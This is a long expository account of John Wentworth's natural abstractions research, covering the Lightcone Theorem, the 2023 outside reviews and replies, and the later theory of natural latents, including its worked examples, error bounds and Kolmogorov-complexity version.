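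Wentworth acknowledged that when theory is ahead of schedule and practice is behind, the theory may not match reality. He wasn't too worried, because theory was only slightly ahead and practice only slightly behind. His next step was to implement the algorithms that the maximum-entropy form implied.

The proof turned out to be wrong. In May 2023 he wrote that he no longer thought the form he had hoped for a year earlier worked. The warning sign now looks more serious than he had judged it, because the practical work was waiting on a result that nobody else had been able to check.

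### The Lightcone Theorem

That admission appears in *The Lightcone Theorem* (May 2023), which Wentworth wrote with contributions from Lorell. His earlier results held only in infinite limits, and simply adding error terms to them gave weak bounds. The new theorem holds exactly for a finite system and a finite number of steps.

It uses the same resampling process with two changes. The process stops after T steps, and each step may redraw several variables at once if none of them are neighbours. (In a causal graph, two variables are neighbours if an arrow joins them or both have arrows into the same variable.) The starting state X⁰ has the same distribution as the system itself, so the final state X does too. The theorem is that, given X⁰, any sets of variables in X that are at least 2T links apart are independent.

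For example, if each variable in a row of 1,000 interacts only with its neighbors, then after five steps the 1st, 11th, 21st and so on are independent of one another given the starting state.

In his proof, Wentworth imagines holding fixed all the variables exactly T links from some region. These variables form a ring that separates the region from everything farther away. The effects of holding the ring fixed spread by at most one link per step, so after T steps they haven't reached the region or anything 2T links away from it. The name comes from physics, where a light cone contains everything that a signal from some event could have reached. A commenter suggested a shorter proof, which Wentworth thought probably worked. The effects of a random choice at one variable spread by at most one link per step, so after T steps, two variables 2T links apart can't have been influenced by any of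 the same choices.

Under the theorem, X⁰ acts as a latent variable, like the bias of a die, except that it makes only distant parts of X independent. The theorem also improves on the Telephone Theorem by covering every direction at once, without requiring a choice of a sequence of layers. But it brings back the graph and its distances, which the 2022 definition was meant to avoid.

A commenter objected that the theorem discards only information that could never have been relevant, whereas a useful abstraction also ignores details that could have mattered but turned out to be noise. Wentworth replied that the resampling itself wipes out many of these details, so the next step was to remove them from X⁰ too. He defined a smaller latent, Λ, as the function that gives ln P(X = x | X⁰) for every possible x. Λ keeps exactly the information in X⁰ that helps predict X.

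Λ is the smallest exact summary, but a much smaller approximate one might be nearly as good. A list of log-probabilities for every possible state is also far too long to store. Wentworth called these two problems, approximation and efficient representation, the main open threads. One idea was to use the eigenvectors of the matrix that describes a single resampling step to find the patterns that fade most slowly as the resampling runs. This worked well in some ways but badly with information measures, because the logarithms of very small probabilities are very large in magnitude.

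Another idea was to divide the system into large regions with gaps of 2T links between them. The regions are independent given Λ, so their joint log-probability given Λ is the sum of their separate log-probabilities. Wentworth hoped to ignore the gaps, an approximation he called "extremely sketchy". Its quality depends on the shape of the system. If the regions are ten times as wide as the gaps, they contain 91% of the variables in a row but only 75% of those in a three-dimensional block. If the approximation held, the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois argument might still give a weaker version of the maximum-entropy form.

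Another commenter pointed out that the choice of regions was arbitrary, and asked how different minds would then arrive at the same abstractions. Wentworth expected different choices to give approximately the same Λ, at least when T was large, but he hadn't proved it. Even if he was right, Λ would combine every abstraction at a given scale, without separating trees from cars, for example. He said he had an account of how to divide it up, separate from the theorem.

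## The outside reviews of 2023 and the replies

By early 2023 Wentworth had been writing about abstraction for more than three years, mostly in forum posts with informal proofs. Readers had to sort the claims he had proved from those he only expected to be true. In March 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review that did much of this sorting. They had met Wentworth to check their understanding and shown him a draft. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who shared many of Wentworth's hopes, published a shorter and harsher review soon afterwards.

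### Minds and mathematics

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that discussions of natural abstractions often conflated two claims. What they called the universality hypothesis is that many minds learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information. Evidence for one needn't support the other, because minds might converge on concepts that have little to do with redundancy, and a theorem about redundant information doesn't show that any mind uses that information.

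The reviewers divided the agenda further, into nine claims. One was that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, which Wentworth had defended in comments but left out of his three-part statement of the hypothesis. In their example of a spinning gear, the temperature is as redundant as the speed, but so are the speed multiplied by the temperature, the speed squared multiplied by the temperature, and endless other combinations that nobody uses. Redundancy alone therefore can't explain why people think about speed and temperature separately.

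It was also unclear which minds the hypothesis covers. Wentworth guessed at the time that it covers "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". A commenter complained that a claim about "most" minds is hard to refute, because its defenders can treat any mind that lacks a concept as an exception.

### What the reviewers proved

The reviewers wrote out full proofs of two results, the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. In their version of the Telephone Theorem, the posterior P(M₀ | Mₙ), which describes what a distant listener should believe about the original message, converges in probability as n grows. Large departures from the limit therefore become ever less likely. This holds for discrete variables and for continuous ones with a probability density.

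Stating the theorem exactly also showed how little it implies. The reviewers' appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, points out that Wentworth's name for the surviving quantity, fₙ, can suggest something simple like a temperature, when fₙ is just the posterior. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, but it puts no limit on their size. He had also written that only quantities "exactly equal between two parts of the system" can conserve information perfectly, which is misleading about the long run, as the repeatedly copied pieces of string show.

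The second proof extended Wentworth's argument to systems whose variables influence each other in both directions, such as neighbouring atoms in a magnet. Here too, most of the distribution must have the exponential form if a small sufficient statistic exists.

The reviewers couldn't do the same for redundant information. It wasn't clear in what sense the endless resampling process converges, so they suggested defining its result as the limit of P(Xᵗ | X⁰) as the number of steps t grows, if that limit exists. Someone would then have to prove that resampling preserves this limit and that anything else it preserves is a function of the limit. Wentworth told them he no longer trusted his proof that resampling keeps interactions local, and he put an 80% probability on the maximum-entropy form being false.

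Another problem appears when every variable has an exact duplicate. Redrawing one variable at a time then preserves all the information, so all of it counts as redundant, however trivial. Redrawing several variables at once would fix this, but nobody had a principled way to choose how many.

Wentworth described to the reviewers an unpublished result that needs neither a chain nor a graph. Suppose 1,000 sensors together carry at most 1 bit of information about some fact Y. Someone removes them one at a time, always choosing the sensor whose removal loses the most information about Y. The losses add up to at most 1 bit, so at least one step loses no more than 0.001 bits. Removing any other sensor at that step would also have lost at most 0.001 bits, so the information the group still carries about Y is almost fully recoverable without any one of its members. The hope was that interesting abstractions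 would appear at these plateaus, where each removal loses so little. But a plateau may contain no information about Y at all, because if only one sensor records Y, it is removed first and the other 999 carry none.

### What the theorems leave out

The criticism most relevant to the hypothesis was that the theorems didn't establish it. No selection theorem showed that minds converge on the same abstractions. The mathematics defined all of a system's redundant information at once, without dividing it into separate concepts. It also didn't show that the summaries are small, so the reviewers objected to Wentworth's description of abstractability as "basically proven". They thought there was good evidence for many of the agenda's claims, but that it came from intuition and examples.

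Wentworth largely agreed, and said he had been "a bit overexcited" about abstractability. His experience with physics had led him to assume that there would be few deterministic constraints, which he now thought was arguably false in general. The criticism has held up well. In 2025 he still called it a wide-open question what trained and evolved systems represent internally.

The reviewers also objected that two minds could hold the same information about trees in forms that no practical computation could translate between. Wentworth agreed completely and said that representation had been his main work for the previous month. But natural latents, which he introduced later, are also defined by probabilities and measured in bits, so the objection applies to them too.

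Wentworth also agreed that the theorems dealt with infinite limits, while most useful abstractions matter only over moderate distances. One reviewer expected most of the remaining work to be turning the infinite results into useful finite ones, and Wentworth conceded that this had been harder than he expected. He has since answered this criticism better than any of the others. The Lightcone Theorem, which came two months later, applies to finite systems, and the results on natural latents include explicit error bounds.

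He resisted the objection that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles on a line are either both near +1 or both near −1, with equal probability. Someone who forgets where one particle is can work out its side from the other, so there is 1 bit of redundant information. Physicists also describe such a system by the particles' centre of mass and the displacement between them. The displacement is near zero in both cases, so it doesn't help someone work out the centre of mass, and the bit is no longer redundant.

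Wentworth replied that the world's local structure strongly favours some variables over others. He said it makes no sense, for example, to use variables that each mix the states of five widely separated patches of space. People can still describe a single patch in different ways, but he argued that this doesn't affect the abstractions as long as the process redraws small groups of variables together. A physicist commented that researchers studying how classical behaviour emerges from quantum mechanics have a similar problem, and that several of them also rely on location in space to solve it.

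One reviewer wasn't convinced by the appeal to locality, because a centre of mass depends on particles that are far apart and is still a reasonable variable. Many small local changes can also add up to one that mixes the whole system. Locality seems to rule out the strangest descriptions, but it doesn't pick out a single best one. The later theory of natural latents has the same problem, since it also requires someone to divide the system into parts first.

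### Why it might matter for alignment

The reviewers agreed that it matters a great deal whether AI systems learn human concepts. If most advanced systems had a simple internal representation of human values, alignment might mainly mean getting an AI to pursue what that representation describes. If they don't share human concepts at all, researchers may need to put more effort into making AI use them. But the reviewers doubted that Wentworth's theory was the best way to find out.

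They were also unsure that a theory of abstraction has to come before theories of agency or values. They compared it to measure theory, which gives probability rigorous foundations, but people can do a lot of useful probability without it. Wentworth answered that the need becomes clear only to people who have tried to solve these problems and repeatedly failed for lack of a theory of abstraction. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it from his answer.

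Wentworth also hoped that the theory would help researchers find good definitions of terms such as "agency" and "modularity". The reviewers thought this unlikely, partly because the theory was about physical systems and these terms are more like mathematical concepts than like "tree". Wentworth thought it more likely than they did, but didn't expect his reasons to be clear to others yet.

Wentworth and the reviewers disagreed most about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Wentworth thought researchers were good at turning small parts of a network into readable steps but lacked a mathematical account of what those parts represent in the world. The reviewers replied that the two tasks go together. People usually understand a network's inputs, such as images, so tracing how the network transforms them can reveal what its internal signals mean.

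Wentworth countered that a neural network already is a list of computational steps applied to inputs that people understand. If such a list were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. He thought existing successes, such as finding edge detectors, depended on those parts being small and simple. One reviewer replied that he agreed about the difficulty but was very unsure how Wentworth's theory would help. His best guess was that the theory would pick out parts of a network that correspond to natural abstractions, after which a few examples would be enough to identify each one. A later commenter noted that other researchers had since found concepts such as "Arabic" in language models, and asked for any sign that Wentworth's work could do the same.

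### Precision, experiments and other fields

The reviewers wanted Wentworth to state his claims more precisely after introducing them. A vague claim is harder to refute than a precise one because a critic needs a counterexample to every reasonable reading of it. Wentworth had hoped that a mathematician would make his work rigorous, but the reviewers observed that none had. The Telephone Theorem had been public for about a year and a half before the reviewers formalised it.

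Wentworth answered that he added formality only when he knew which formality was right. He expected finite approximations to replace his infinite limits, so he had sketched proofs only in as much detail as he thought would survive the change. He also thought that academic incentives push people to make work easy to defend, even when this slows the search for truth. One of the reviewers accepted much of this but still thought that more precision would help Wentworth reach true results faster, and the failure of the maximum-entropy proof supports that view.

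The lack of major experiments worried the reviewers more, because Wentworth himself called the hypothesis mainly empirical. In April, September and December 2021, he had sounded optimistic about running tests soon. He replied to the reviewers that he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though much of it was hard to show to others. The details he hadn't settled made it difficult to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing.

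This argument has some merit. A test that resampled a finite system forever would lose any imperfect redundancy, so finding no abstractions might only mean that the definition was wrong. But the same reasoning could justify putting off tests for as long as the theory kept changing, and a failed test can show which definition to abandon.

*Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* proposes experiments that didn't have to wait. They use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image:

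1. Train a model to estimate the probability of any image.
2. Train a second program to reduce each image to a summary that carries as little information as possible, while keeping the pixels independent of one another given the summary.
3. Check whether the summary records which digit it is and the style of the handwriting, and little else.
4. Separately, redraw the pixels of an image one at a time for many rounds, and see whether a six remains a six in the same style.

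The reviewers expected difficulties. The information measures might take too much computation, the model might give high probabilities to images that look nothing like digits, and a summary with the right content might still be unreadable. Wentworth liked the ideas and said he had run similar simple checks on MNIST networks the previous summer, using information at a distance. According to *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, large tests were still to come when he applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for money to continue the research and perhaps release products that would test his hypotheses.

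The reviewers also thought that Wentworth engaged too little with other fields. Machine learning researchers already had methods for compressing data while keeping what is relevant to a chosen variable, and had spent years comparing what different networks learn, with mixed results. Networks trained on images often develop similar internal parts, but McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that the same language model generalised differently across separate training runs. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that networks trained on small algebra problems learned different representations, even with the same design and the same data in the same order.

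A commenter added learning theory to the list of neglected fields, arguing that a claim about what all minds learn should account for how much data and computation each abstraction takes to learn. Wentworth's point-by-point reply didn't address the criticism about other fields. He had told the reviewers privately that one existing theory of redundancy, partial information decomposition, didn't suit his purposes because it dealt with small systems. The gap has narrowed since then. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, lists a later paper on natural latents by Wentworth and Lorell and one on causality between levels of abstraction that Lang co-wrote.

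One of the reviewers later stood by the criticisms but wished they had been blunter. He thought Wentworth's writing had been "wildly more optimistic" than the reviewers were, and that their review hadn't made this clear enough.

### Soares's review

Soares, one of the reviewers, had once worked on the idea of natural abstractions himself. He had hoped that concepts such as "window" would turn out to resemble the energy of a gas, which even a superintelligence has to use. Before his review, he had questioned Wentworth online and during a shared journey of about 36 hours. He liked Wentworth's intuitions and ambition, but found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely.

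His clearest example was about markets. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market can pass up certain gains without anyone being able to drain it of money. Suppose an outsider offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. Alice refuses. The outsider then offers the reverse, and Bob refuses. Accepting both deals would have left each of them $2 richer.

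Soares replied that sufficiently capable traders wouldn't let this happen. They would accept both deals, or take one and split the gain. If they couldn't pay each other, they could agree in advance to accept whichever deal came along, before knowing whom it would favour. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation and later conceded the point in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with Lorell.

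In that essay's example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy less than either, while David likes it more. John therefore vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract under which John gives up his veto with some probability and David gives up his with another. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only overall effect is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, which both prefer. Contracts like this push a group towards acting as a single utility maximiser. The argument assumes that both expect the same offers, because otherwise they may find no contract that suits them both.

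This undercuts Wentworth's earlier idea that a committee is the natural model of an agent. It matters less for bacteria and real markets, whose parts often can't make such contracts. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding losses.

Soares examined a version of Wentworth's claim that the redundant information F accounts for everything distant parts of a system have in common. In this version, once F is known, any finite-entropy fact about the system shares less and less information with variables further along a list. Soares didn't doubt this, but he learned from Wentworth that the list can't repeat variables and so must be infinite. He then found a case in which the infinite answer wasn't the limit of the finite ones, and protested that "there are only finitely many windows!"

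The coin flip with unreliable copies, each wrong 1% of the time, illustrates the difficulty. With any finite number of copies, F is empty, yet one copy still shares about 0.92 bits with a large group of the others. With infinitely many copies, F contains the majority value, and the copies share no further information once F is known. The theorem describes the infinite case exactly but does not show what happens with a million copies.

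Soares also worked through the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which involves an unknown, Θ, that makes distant parts of a system independent, and G, a summary of the observations that keeps all their information about Θ. A small Θ doesn't guarantee a small G, though Wentworth had been treating it as if it did. If 1,000 measurements have normally distributed errors of known size, their average contains all their information about the true value. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are common, the true value is still a single number, but any summary much shorter than the full list of measurements loses information about it. Soares thought that assuming a small G exists came close to assuming the conclusion. Wentworth called this a "great big gap" and thanked him for pointing it out.

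Wentworth's confidence in describing the results exasperated Soares more than the gaps did. Soares believed that researchers need to be able to trust one another's accounts of what their theorems show, and he asked Wentworth to be more careful. One commenter hadn't felt misled, because they had regularly heard Wentworth say that the field was at an early stage and the mathematics was not yet robust. Soares had heard similar caveats and still thought the results were oversold.

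Wentworth replied that he and Soares had talked when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak, partly because he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be. He doubted that this fully explained their different impressions. Soares still wanted to see a repaired theorem and was glad that Wentworth was pursuing the idea. But he expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind used would depend heavily on its design, training and goals.

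## Natural latents, 2023 to 2024

Wentworth's earlier definitions depended on exact or infinite conditions, so a small error could eliminate an abstraction. Suppose two memory chips store the same random bit, except that one of them stores the wrong value once in a million times. The chips still share 0.99998 bits of information, but the Telephone Theorem requires exact agreement, so the abstraction drops from one bit to zero.

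At the end of 2024, Wentworth said that handling approximation had been the biggest problem with his mathematics of abstraction. He thought natural latents, which he and Lorell published in December 2023, had basically solved it. The two also tried to apply the theory in an image editor.

### Mediation and redundancy

The definition starts with a system divided into parts, X₁ to Xₙ, and a joint distribution P(X) over them. A latent Λ is any rule for drawing a value given all the parts, written P(Λ | X). A latent is natural if it meets two conditions.

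Mediation means that the parts are independent given the latent:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

Redundancy means that leaving out any one part loses no information about the latent. Writing X₋ᵢ for all the parts except Xᵢ,

P(Λ | X) = P(Λ | X₋ᵢ) for every i.

A mediating latent accounts for everything the parts of a system have in common, and a redundant latent contains no information about the system that is found in only one part.

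Both conditions can hold approximately, with errors measured in bits. The mediation error is the KL divergence between the true distribution and one in which the parts are independent given Λ. With two parts, it equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). The redundancy error for a part is I(Λ; Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ), the information about Λ that someone loses by leaving that part out. If Λ is the bit on the reliable chip, the mediation error is zero and the largest redundancy error is 0.00002 bits, so the rare fault now makes almost no difference.

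Wentworth and Lorell also use a stronger redundancy condition, under which any single part is enough to recover the latent. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two parts, but the stronger one gives tighter error bounds when there are more. They came to treat it as the usual condition to look for.

### Why two natural latents agree

The central theorem compares two latents over the same system. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ contains no information about the system that Λ lacks:

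I(Λ′; X | Λ) = 0.

The theorem also assumes that Λ and Λ′ are independent given X. This is reasonable if two minds built their models separately and the only connection between them is the data.

Wentworth and Lorell picture Λ as a pipe between the two parts. If both parts contain some piece of information, it must have gone through the pipe. In the exact case, the proof takes four steps:

1. Pick any value λ of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given λ, so every value of X₁ that λ allows can occur together with every value of X₂ that λ allows.
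2. Take one such pair, a and b. By redundancy, someone who sees only a should have the same beliefs about Λ′ as someone who sees both. The same is true of someone who sees only b. So P(Λ′ | X₁ = a) = P(Λ′ | X₂ = b).
3. This holds for every pair that λ allows. If b stays fixed while a varies, the beliefs about Λ′ can't change, and the same is true if a stays fixed while b varies.
4. Every state of the system that λ allows therefore leads to the same beliefs about Λ′. Since λ has nothing to add about Λ′ for someone who knows X, this makes Λ′ and X independent given Λ.

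Now suppose Λ and Λ′ are both natural. Each of them mediates and each is redundant, so the theorem applies in both directions, and

P(X | Λ) = P(X | Λ, Λ′) = P(X | Λ′).

Someone who learns the value of Λ and someone who learns the value of Λ′ end up with the same beliefs about the system.

The theorem also implies that a natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates and the largest that is redundant. For two distant patches of a gas, pressure and temperature together are approximately a natural latent. A full history of all the gas in between also mediates, because it makes the patches independent, so it must contain the pressure and temperature. Whether the temperature is above 50°C is redundant, because either patch reveals it, so it can be determined from the pressure and temperature.

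*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies this to Alice's biased die and Bob's neural network. Alice can check that the first 100 numbers and the next 100 are independent given the die's bias, and that she can estimate the bias from either set. If the two sets are also independent given some activations (internal signals) in Bob's network, those activations must encode at least the bias. If the activations can instead be recovered from either set alone, they encode at most the bias, and perhaps only part of it, such as how often a 1 or a 2 comes up. Activations that meet both conditions carry the same information about the numbers as the bias does.

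The assumption that the two latents are connected only through the data is necessary. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent coin flips, Λ is an unrelated third flip, and Λ′ records whether Λ matches X₁. Λ mediates because X₁ and X₂ are already independent. Λ′ is redundant because neither X₁ nor X₂ reveals anything about it. But Λ and Λ′ together determine X₁. To rule out such cases, Wentworth and Lorell replace Λ with a fresh draw from P(Λ | X), which has the same relationship to X but is connected to Λ′ only through X.

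Two natural latents can also differ in ways unrelated to the system. For example, one might be a coin's bias, and the other that bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on a particular day. In June 2024 Wentworth and Lorell proved that if the system nearly determines both latents, each is nearly a function of the other. A stricter, deterministic version of the theory came later and had its own open problem.

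*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* gives an argument for requiring mediation and redundancy, and none of Wentworth's earlier definitions had an argument like it. Suppose Alice wants a latent that is sure to be contained in any latent Bob might use that explains all the dependence between the parts. Bob could use all the parts except X₃ as his latent, because given those parts only X₃ can still vary, so no dependence remains. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from all the parts except X₃. The same argument applies to every other part, which gives the redundancy condition. Her own latent also has to explain the dependence, which is the mediation condition. So only a natural latent can give her this guarantee, and the theorem shows that every natural latent does, if Alice's latent may include some noise of its own.

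The guarantee still requires Alice and Bob to divide the system into the same parts, an assumption that Wentworth and Lorell call crucial. They usually defend it by appealing to space and time. Any agent's sensors are in particular places at particular times, so Wentworth expects different agents to agree about which things are near each other.

### How errors enter

The approximate version of the theorem has a short derivation too. Let δ be the mediation error of Λ, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the redundancy errors of Λ′ for leaving out X₁ and X₂. The information that Λ′ has and Λ lacks splits into two terms:

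I(Λ′; X | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁, Λ).

The last term is at most ε₂, because Λ′ depends on Λ only through the system. The other term can't be larger than the information that X₁ has about X₂ and Λ′ together, given Λ. That is δ for X₂, plus at most ε₁ for Λ′. So

I(Λ′; X | Λ) ≤ δ + ε₁ + ε₂.

Small errors in the conditions therefore produce a small error in the conclusion. Wentworth and Lorell's published bound is looser, at twice the sum of the errors, but it also allows a small direct connection between the two latents.

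They derived it by manipulating causal graphs. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* lists the rules for doing this. Each rule takes graphs that a distribution satisfies to within some error and produces another graph that it satisfies to within a known error. For example, reversing the arrows in a simple chain of variables adds no error. One reader spent two or three days proving the natural latents theorem from the standard axioms of independence and got weaker bounds. Another reader, checking the proof, found that a rule for reordering variables lacked a necessary condition. Wentworth acknowledged the mistake, which didn't affect the theorem.

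With more than two parts, the redundancy errors for all the parts add up. In a large system, the bound can then be too weak to be useful, even if leaving out any one part loses very little information. One remedy is to find a latent that can be recovered from either half of the system, so the two-part bound applies again.

### Two batches of coin flips

In the earlier example of Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between them. The bias is also roughly redundant, because either batch alone is enough to estimate it to within about 0.016.

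In bits, the redundancy is less impressive. One batch has 4.4 bits of information about the bias, while both together have 4.9, so someone who leaves out a batch loses half a bit. Some other candidates do much worse:

| Candidate latent | Mediation error (bits) | Largest redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | 0 | 0.5 |
| The whole first batch | 0 | 722 |
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 |
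| The majority side in the first batch | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| The total number of heads | 5.1 | 6.1 |

The whole first batch mediates, because someone who knows every flip in it can learn nothing more about it from the second batch. But it isn't redundant, because its exact sequence can't be recovered from the second batch alone. A constant is perfectly redundant, since its value is known in advance, but it explains none of the dependence between the batches. The majority side is nearly redundant but explains only about a quarter of the dependence.

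The total number of heads does surprisingly badly as a natural latent, even though it keeps all the information the flips contain about the bias, because it is too precise. Someone who knows that there were 1,100 heads in all and 560 in the first batch can conclude that the second batch had exactly 540, so the batches are far from independent given the total. The bias avoids this problem because even 2,000 flips leave a little uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell say that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this point.

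According to the bound, any latent that makes the batches independent can miss at most 1 of the 4.9 bits of information that the flips contain about the bias. Longer batches don't reduce that error, because doubling the data always adds about half a bit, but they make it a smaller share of the total. Treating each flip as a separate part doesn't help much either, because leaving out one flip of 2,000 loses only 0.0004 bits, but this adds up to 0.7 bits over all the flips.

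Some systems have no natural latent. With only three flips of the coin, no single flip is enough to estimate the bias. Any latent that someone could recover from one flip would have to be nearly equivalent to that flip, but the other two flips don't determine that flip's result. The theory doesn't guarantee that the systems people care about have natural latents, as the 2,000 flips do.

### What carried over from the earlier definitions

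The new definition doesn't mention distance or a graph, but distance still matters when choosing the parts. Neighbouring patches of gas affect each other directly, so they aren't independent even given the temperature and pressure. Patches that are far enough apart are approximately independent given the same information. Wentworth and Lorell expect many choices of well-separated parts to give nearly the same latent.

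Natural latents also change when matter changes phase. In the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, tiny magnets on a grid each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. If this tendency is weak, distant regions are independent and the natural latent is empty. If it is strong, most of the magnets point the same way, and that direction is a natural latent over distant regions. Similarly, when a gas freezes, the solid's position and orientation replace the gas's pressure and temperature as the natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell regard the defining feature of a phase change as a change in which variables are natural, not just in their values.

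A commenter objected that even distant patches of gas aren't really independent given the temperature and pressure. If one side of a sealed room started out warmer, the positions and speeds of the molecules still contain traces of this after the temperature evens out. A sufficiently powerful computer could find these traces by comparing the patches, but the commenter argued that limited minds can't keep track of them. Temperature is therefore a natural latent only relative to a limited observer's probabilities.

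Constraints also remain essential. If every combination of values is possible, step 2 of the proof implies that a redundant latent contains no information about the system, so an exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent. In the approximate case, some combinations must be very unlikely. For example, if one patch of gas is at 10°C, another patch must almost never be at 20°C. The need for constraints also blocks the simplest proof that natural latents have the maximum-entropy form, which again relies on the Hammersley–Clifford theorem. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that some version of the argument would work.

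In the coin example, the bias was already a candidate latent and only had to be checked. Usually no candidate is given, and *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* constructs one by resampling. The 2022 procedure resampled one variable at a time, indefinitely, while this one resamples all the parts once, simultaneously, each from its distribution given the others. The paper argues that the resampled system, used as a latent, is reasonably close to being as natural as any latent could be.

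### When predictions differ slightly

The theorem allows errors in the latents but still assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that similar predictions aren't enough. Suppose a cable transmits a million random bits at a time. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and the output matches the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵.

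Alice's and Bob's predictions are about 50 bits apart in KL divergence, but their concepts differ by a million bits. The million-bit message is a natural latent over the input and output for Alice, while an empty latent is natural for Bob to within about a billionth of a bit.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because 50 bits is a lot of evidence and a single transmission would settle who is right. A commenter also questioned whether the behaviour was undesirable. A short paper reporting a clever experiment can change how researchers divide up the brain, so small amounts of information should sometimes lead to very different concepts. For alignment, though, the example means that similar average behaviour doesn't show that a network has human concepts.

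Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix. If Alice and Bob each calculate a latent by resampling, their latents still contain very different amounts of information, but Alice and Bob differ by only about 100 bits over what each value implies about the cable. A general bound followed in July 2024, but it gets worse as the number of parts grows. In August, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* addressed what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. It showed that a latent that is robustly natural over a mixture of distributions is natural over each of them.

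### Natural latents without probabilities

In July 2024, Wentworth and Lorell's *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* extended the theory to Solomonoff inductors, ideal predictors that combine every program that could have produced their observations and give more weight to shorter ones. This version replaces probability with Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a bit string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y.

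The parts are now strings x₁ to xₙ, and the latent Λ is a string too. A computer reconstructs each xᵢ from Λ and a string φᵢ of individual details. The two conditions become:

- Mediation: for some details φ₁ to φₙ, Λ and all the details together are within ε bits of the shortest description, in this form, of the whole collection.
- Redundancy: for each xᵢ, there are details such that Λ and those details are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of xᵢ alone.

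Suppose three computer files each begin with the same million random bits and continue with a million random bits of their own. Let Λ be the shared beginning. Describing all three files with Λ and each file's own bits takes 4 million bits, and describing one file with Λ and its own bits takes 2 million. No shorter descriptions are possible, so Λ is a natural latent. If Λ also included the first file's own bits, the collection would still take 4 million bits, but the second file would take 3 million, so redundancy would fail. If Λ were empty, each file would still take 2 million bits, but the collection would take 6 million, so mediation would fail.

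The theorem has the same form as before. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where O means "up to a constant factor" and x is the whole collection. For the three files, the logarithm is only about 22. So if two strings are both natural, a short program can turn either one into the other.

In this version, Alice and Bob don't need to agree on probabilities or even predictions, as long as they have the same data and use the same programming language. A reviewer took the result as a sign that natural latents aren't just a by-product of working with causal graphs, but noted that the essay gave no rigorous examples. The main practical drawback is that no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

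The bar in the title is in a foreign country. A customer points to someone else's unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a picture on the menu, and the customer agrees and gets the expected drink. If the bartender had been classifying drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, the customer might have expected a blue drink and got a pink one. They can't have exchanged enough examples to rule out every such misunderstanding.

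Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the customer and the bartender both sort the drinks into groups so that each group has a natural latent and different groups share no information. Only one sorting can meet these conditions, because any two drinks that share information must be in the same group and any two that don't must be in different ones. With eight drinks, for example, the groups might be 1, 2, 5 and 7; 3 and 4; and 6 and 8. Because natural latents are unique, the customer and the bartender will also have equivalent recipes for each group. If the customer points to drink 7, the bartender combines the recipe for its group with new random details, and the result is what the customer had in mind.

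Real drinks don't divide up like this, because beer and wine share information about alcohol, water and glasses. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the groups only need to be independent given what the customer and bartender both already know. This shifts much of the problem to that background knowledge, which the two must share and know they share. Wentworth and Lorell guess that natural latents organise most of it too. They also assume that the customer and bartender already divide the world into the same individual drinks, and call this their most egregious simplification. The reviewer thought that the appeal to background knowledge needed more support, and that categories depend partly on which features someone cares about.

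### Clusters and the meanings of words

*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, from June 2024, uses the probabilistic version to address how people who learn a word from different examples end up with the same meaning. Wentworth and Lorell propose that many words refer to clusters of similar things, and that natural latents explain why different people find the same clusters.

The category "dog" involves two natural latents. Whether something is a dog is a natural latent over its features, because its face, bark or genome is enough to identify it, and many of its features are roughly independent given that it is a dog. The general statistics of dogs are a natural latent over individual dogs. One dog isn't enough to estimate them, since it may have only three legs, but a random group of 1,000 dogs is enough. The definition is circular, because the statistics depend on which animals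 count as dogs, and which animals count as dogs depends on the statistics. Ordinary clustering programs handle the same circularity by alternating between assigning members and recalculating the statistics until neither changes, and they usually settle on one of a small number of solutions.

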